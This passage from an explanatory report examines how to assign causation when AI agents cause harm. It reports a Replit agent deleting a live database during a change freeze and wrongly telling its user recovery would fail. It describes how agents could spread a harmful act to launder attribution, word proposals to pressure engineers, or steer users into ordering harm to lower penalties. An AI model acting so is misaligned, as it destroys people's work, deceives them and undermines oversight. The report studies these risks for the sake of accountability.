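| Reviewers would have refused, but an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted it by hand | No | Yes | Both |

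The published accounts don't show which row is correct. A penalty for actual causes would apply to Kiro in all three rows, and it wouldn't stop Amazon from also correcting the permissions. Amazon says it now requires peer review for access to live systems. The two sides disagree about which cause to emphasize, and neither test can settle that.

### Evidence from the parties under suspicion

In another case, people disagree about whether an agent did anything at all. In October 2026, sources told the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server, where it erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relays their estimate that many hundreds of days of work were lost and could not be restored. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was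 involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the season again, but the launch has moved to 2027. A definition of causation doesn't help here until someone establishes whether a person or an agent sent the command.

An agent's own explanation of a loss is poor evidence. Crane's agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. SFist (2025) reports that in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, then wrote that it had "panicked". It also told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the data would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it.

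Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a way to collect better evidence from systems in which several AI agents work together. They say the agents under suspicion usually produce the log, so they would place recorders outside the agents' control at five points: when an agent calls its language model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory, or delegates a task. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a deleted entry leaves a visible gap. The agents' explanations go into the record too, but investigators may not treat them as evidence of a cause.

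The proposal targets what Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering, in which agents spread a harmful act over several interchangeable participants until none of them is a but-for cause. Agents that expect an investigation could do this on purpose, but it can also happen by accident, as when two robots walk into a vase together and either alone would have broken it.

### Replaying a run with one agent removed

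The recorders also save what investigators need to run the episode again: the random seed and settings the language models used, the exact versions of the models, and every reply that the tools gave. A replay then works as follows:

1. Start the agents from the recorded inputs. The tools give their recorded replies, and nothing outside the replay changes.
2. Suppress one agent, or one event. The other agents simply receive nothing from it.
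3. Let the others act again, including by making up for what is missing, and see whether the harm still occurs.
4. Repeat with some events pinned at their recorded values.

If X is whatever the investigator suppressed, its effect is

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm with X suppressed)

A faithful replay nearly always reproduces the harm, so v(X) is roughly the chance that removing X would have prevented it. Step 3 is therefore the but-for test, and step 4 is Halpern's 2015 test. Suppose one agent deletes a file that a second agent would have deleted if the first hadn't. In step 3, the investigator suppresses the first agent, the second deletes the file, and v is 0. In step 4, the investigator also keeps the second agent inactive, as it actually was, and the file survives, so the first agent is a cause.

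An investigator who can't repeat a run exactly makes many replays and reports a range. For example, if the harm recurs in every replay with the agent and in 20 of 100 without it, the estimated effect is 0.80, with a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.88. If the harm recurs in 4 of only 20 replays without the agent, the estimate is the same but the interval widens to about 0.62 to 0.98. Sardianos and colleagues count an event as a cause only if the bottom of the interval is above a threshold stated with the finding. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent is a cause on the first set of replays but not on the second. They also limit how many events the investigator may pin, and they warn that finding no cause within that limit does not clear anyone.

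To detect laundering, they compare the effect of removing all the agents at once with the effects of removing them one at a time:

ρ = [v(all agents) − the sum of v(each agent)] / v(all agents)

They call ρ the synergy residual. It is 1 when removing all the agents prevents the harm but removing any one of them alone doesn't reduce it. The table, which is not from the paper, gives the residual for four ways of deleting a file.

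| How the agents delete the file | Effect of removing each agent alone | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| One agent deletes it, and a second is irrelevant | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Two agents must both act | 1, 1 | −1 |
| Two agents both act, and either would have been enough | 0, 0 | 1 |
| A coordinator must give permission, and then two agents act, either of which would have been enough | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The residual can miss redundancy. In the last row, the two agents that do the deleting are as interchangeable as in the row above, but the coordinator's effect cancels out the signal. Agents that wanted to hide their redundancy could add a step that needs somebody's permission. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed cases. They would also report Shapley shares, which work better here, giving the coordinator 2/3 and each of the other two agents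 1/6. Those shares always divide the whole effect among the agents, so the residual is still needed to show how much of it came from their combination.

HANSARD is so far only a design, and Sardianos and colleagues report no tests of it. Weinberg (2025) computed a related synergy index and Shapley shares in *MACIE*, but on simulated learning tasks rather than real incidents. The index reached 0.461 in cooperative tasks.

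Sardianos and colleagues think the largest gap in their proposal is the question of when a replay is valid. A provider may change a model without notice, and in that case the researchers would make no causal claim. The interval doesn't cover this kind of error because it measures only the variation between replays. Recorded replies are also limited to what the agent did the first time. If Crane's agent had not found the token, it might have looked elsewhere, and the record has no reply for a file the agent never opened.

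People are harder to replay than agents. An investigator can remove a user's instruction and rerun the agents, but after removing an agent's action, the investigator has to guess what the user would have typed next. Keeping the user's messages as recorded avoids this guess and is enough for the actual-cause test. It can't show what would have happened if the user had been free to respond differently, which the but-for test requires.

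The operator also has to install the recorders before anything goes wrong. Without them, any account of an incident is only a hypothesis under the proposal. Even after a successful replay, naming the person or company responsible would require supporting independent records from a separate organization. By that standard, Amazon could use its own logs to argue that the permissions were a cause, but not to establish who was answerable for them.

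### Marking actions before an agent takes them

A replay comes too late for data that nobody can restore, so other work labels actions in advance. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes:

| Class | What it means | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Somebody saved the earlier state, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
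| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good, or has other effects that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without approval |

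Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. They classed 333 as having no effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. When Sufi rated a sample again, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Caution would also mean frequent interruptions. On 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack, their main policy would have paused for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times a run.

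A label describes what one successful action does under stated conditions, and those conditions can differ between two ways of getting the same result. On Railway, a deletion made through the website could be reversed for 48 hours, while the command that Crane's agent used deleted data immediately, so a single label for "delete" would have been wrong for one of them.

Labels can also become wrong when somebody else changes the same system. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer add to it, and restored the saved copy. Every time, this brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. In a similar test with a database, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the row. With Git, a system that stores successive versions of a project, the standard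 undo command removed a colleague's later version from the current branch and left the agent's in place.

An agent penalized for irreversible change would have a reason to carry out these undos, since they appear to reverse its own effect. The table below, which is not from the paper, shows whether each baseline from the earlier sections would penalize the agent for the other person's lost work. It assumes that this person would have edited the file anyway but would have entered the row only because the table to hold it existed.

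| What the agent undoes | Starting state | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its edit to a file that a colleague has since extended | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Its creation of a table to which a colleague has since added a row | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inaction baseline misses the lost row because the row would never have existed without the agent. The stepwise baseline catches both losses because the paragraph and the row would both have survived if the agent had done nothing at that moment.

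Safer ways of undoing a change avoid the problem without a drawback. A merge removed the agent's words and kept the colleague's when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, the merge stopped without changing the file. In all these tests, the colleague wrote only after the agent had finished, so the tests don't show what happens when both write at once.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* marks side effects by comparing an action with doing nothing, but sets the price by comparing the action with a "safe default" that keeps the same aim. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is to log a proposal to delete it. The price is the action's risk minus the default's risk, or zero if that is negative. The paper proves that an agent can't lower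 the total price by splitting an action into smaller ones within the same contractual limits, but the proof doesn't automatically cover work the agent passes to other agents.

The scheme has a gap when people act on what the agent leaves behind. An agent that logs a proposal to delete a table has taken the safe default, so its charge is zero, even if it words the proposal to get a hurried engineer to approve it. The paper also assumes that each action's contribution to the total exposure can be observed and attributed to that action under the contract. When a person and an agent change one system together, that attribution would itself be in dispute. The paper is purely theoretical and leaves testing to companion work.

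### How people divide causation between a human and an AI

Managers, journalists and juries still have to decide what caused a loss when the evidence doesn't settle it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports five online experiments on how people make that decision. Participants from the UK and the US read a short story in which a user and an AI system were both involved in hacking bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 as a cause of the losses. They also rated blame, foreseeability and how likely the losses would have been without that party.

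In the first experiment, 50 participants read that a user had asked an AI to make money and the AI had chosen to do it by hacking. On average, they rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. The second experiment, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. The third, with another 160, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking.

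| Story | Human as a cause | AI as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| The human orders the hacking, and the AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| The AI orders the hacking, and the human carries it out | 84 | 56 |
| The human asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI asks for money, and the human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 |

(These are the means in the paper's table of results. Its text gives slightly different figures for the swapped stories, such as 25 instead of 27.)

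When one party only asked for money and the other chose to hack to get it, participants saw the one that chose to hack as the main cause. When one party ordered the hacking and the other obeyed, they saw the human as the main cause in either role. In all four roles, participants also gave a human a higher score than an AI that had done the same thing. The scores changed little when the AI chose its own goal as well as the means: 78 for the AI and 48 for the human. The paper suggests that people think an AI following orders has less autonomy than a person following orders.

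These ratings don't follow the but-for test. When the human ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about as likely without the human (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22), but they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause.

The ratings also changed with how the story described the parties. In the fourth experiment, the story added a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In the fifth, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user's actions were the same.

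Such results are useful for predicting how a jury or the public might react, since legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. Participants rated stories whose facts were fixed in advance, so an investigator can't use their answers to determine whether Amazon's reviewers would have stopped Kiro. All five experiments also used variations of one story about hacking banks, and questionnaire ratings may differ from decisions in a real dispute. The judgments also don't confirm any of the formal definitions, and Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Saxena and others in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched what people said.

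If penalties were proportional to these ratings, an AI agent would receive 0.80 of the full penalty for choosing to hack and 0.62 for hacking on explicit orders. It could therefore reduce its penalty by steering the user into spelling out the harmful step and then obeying.
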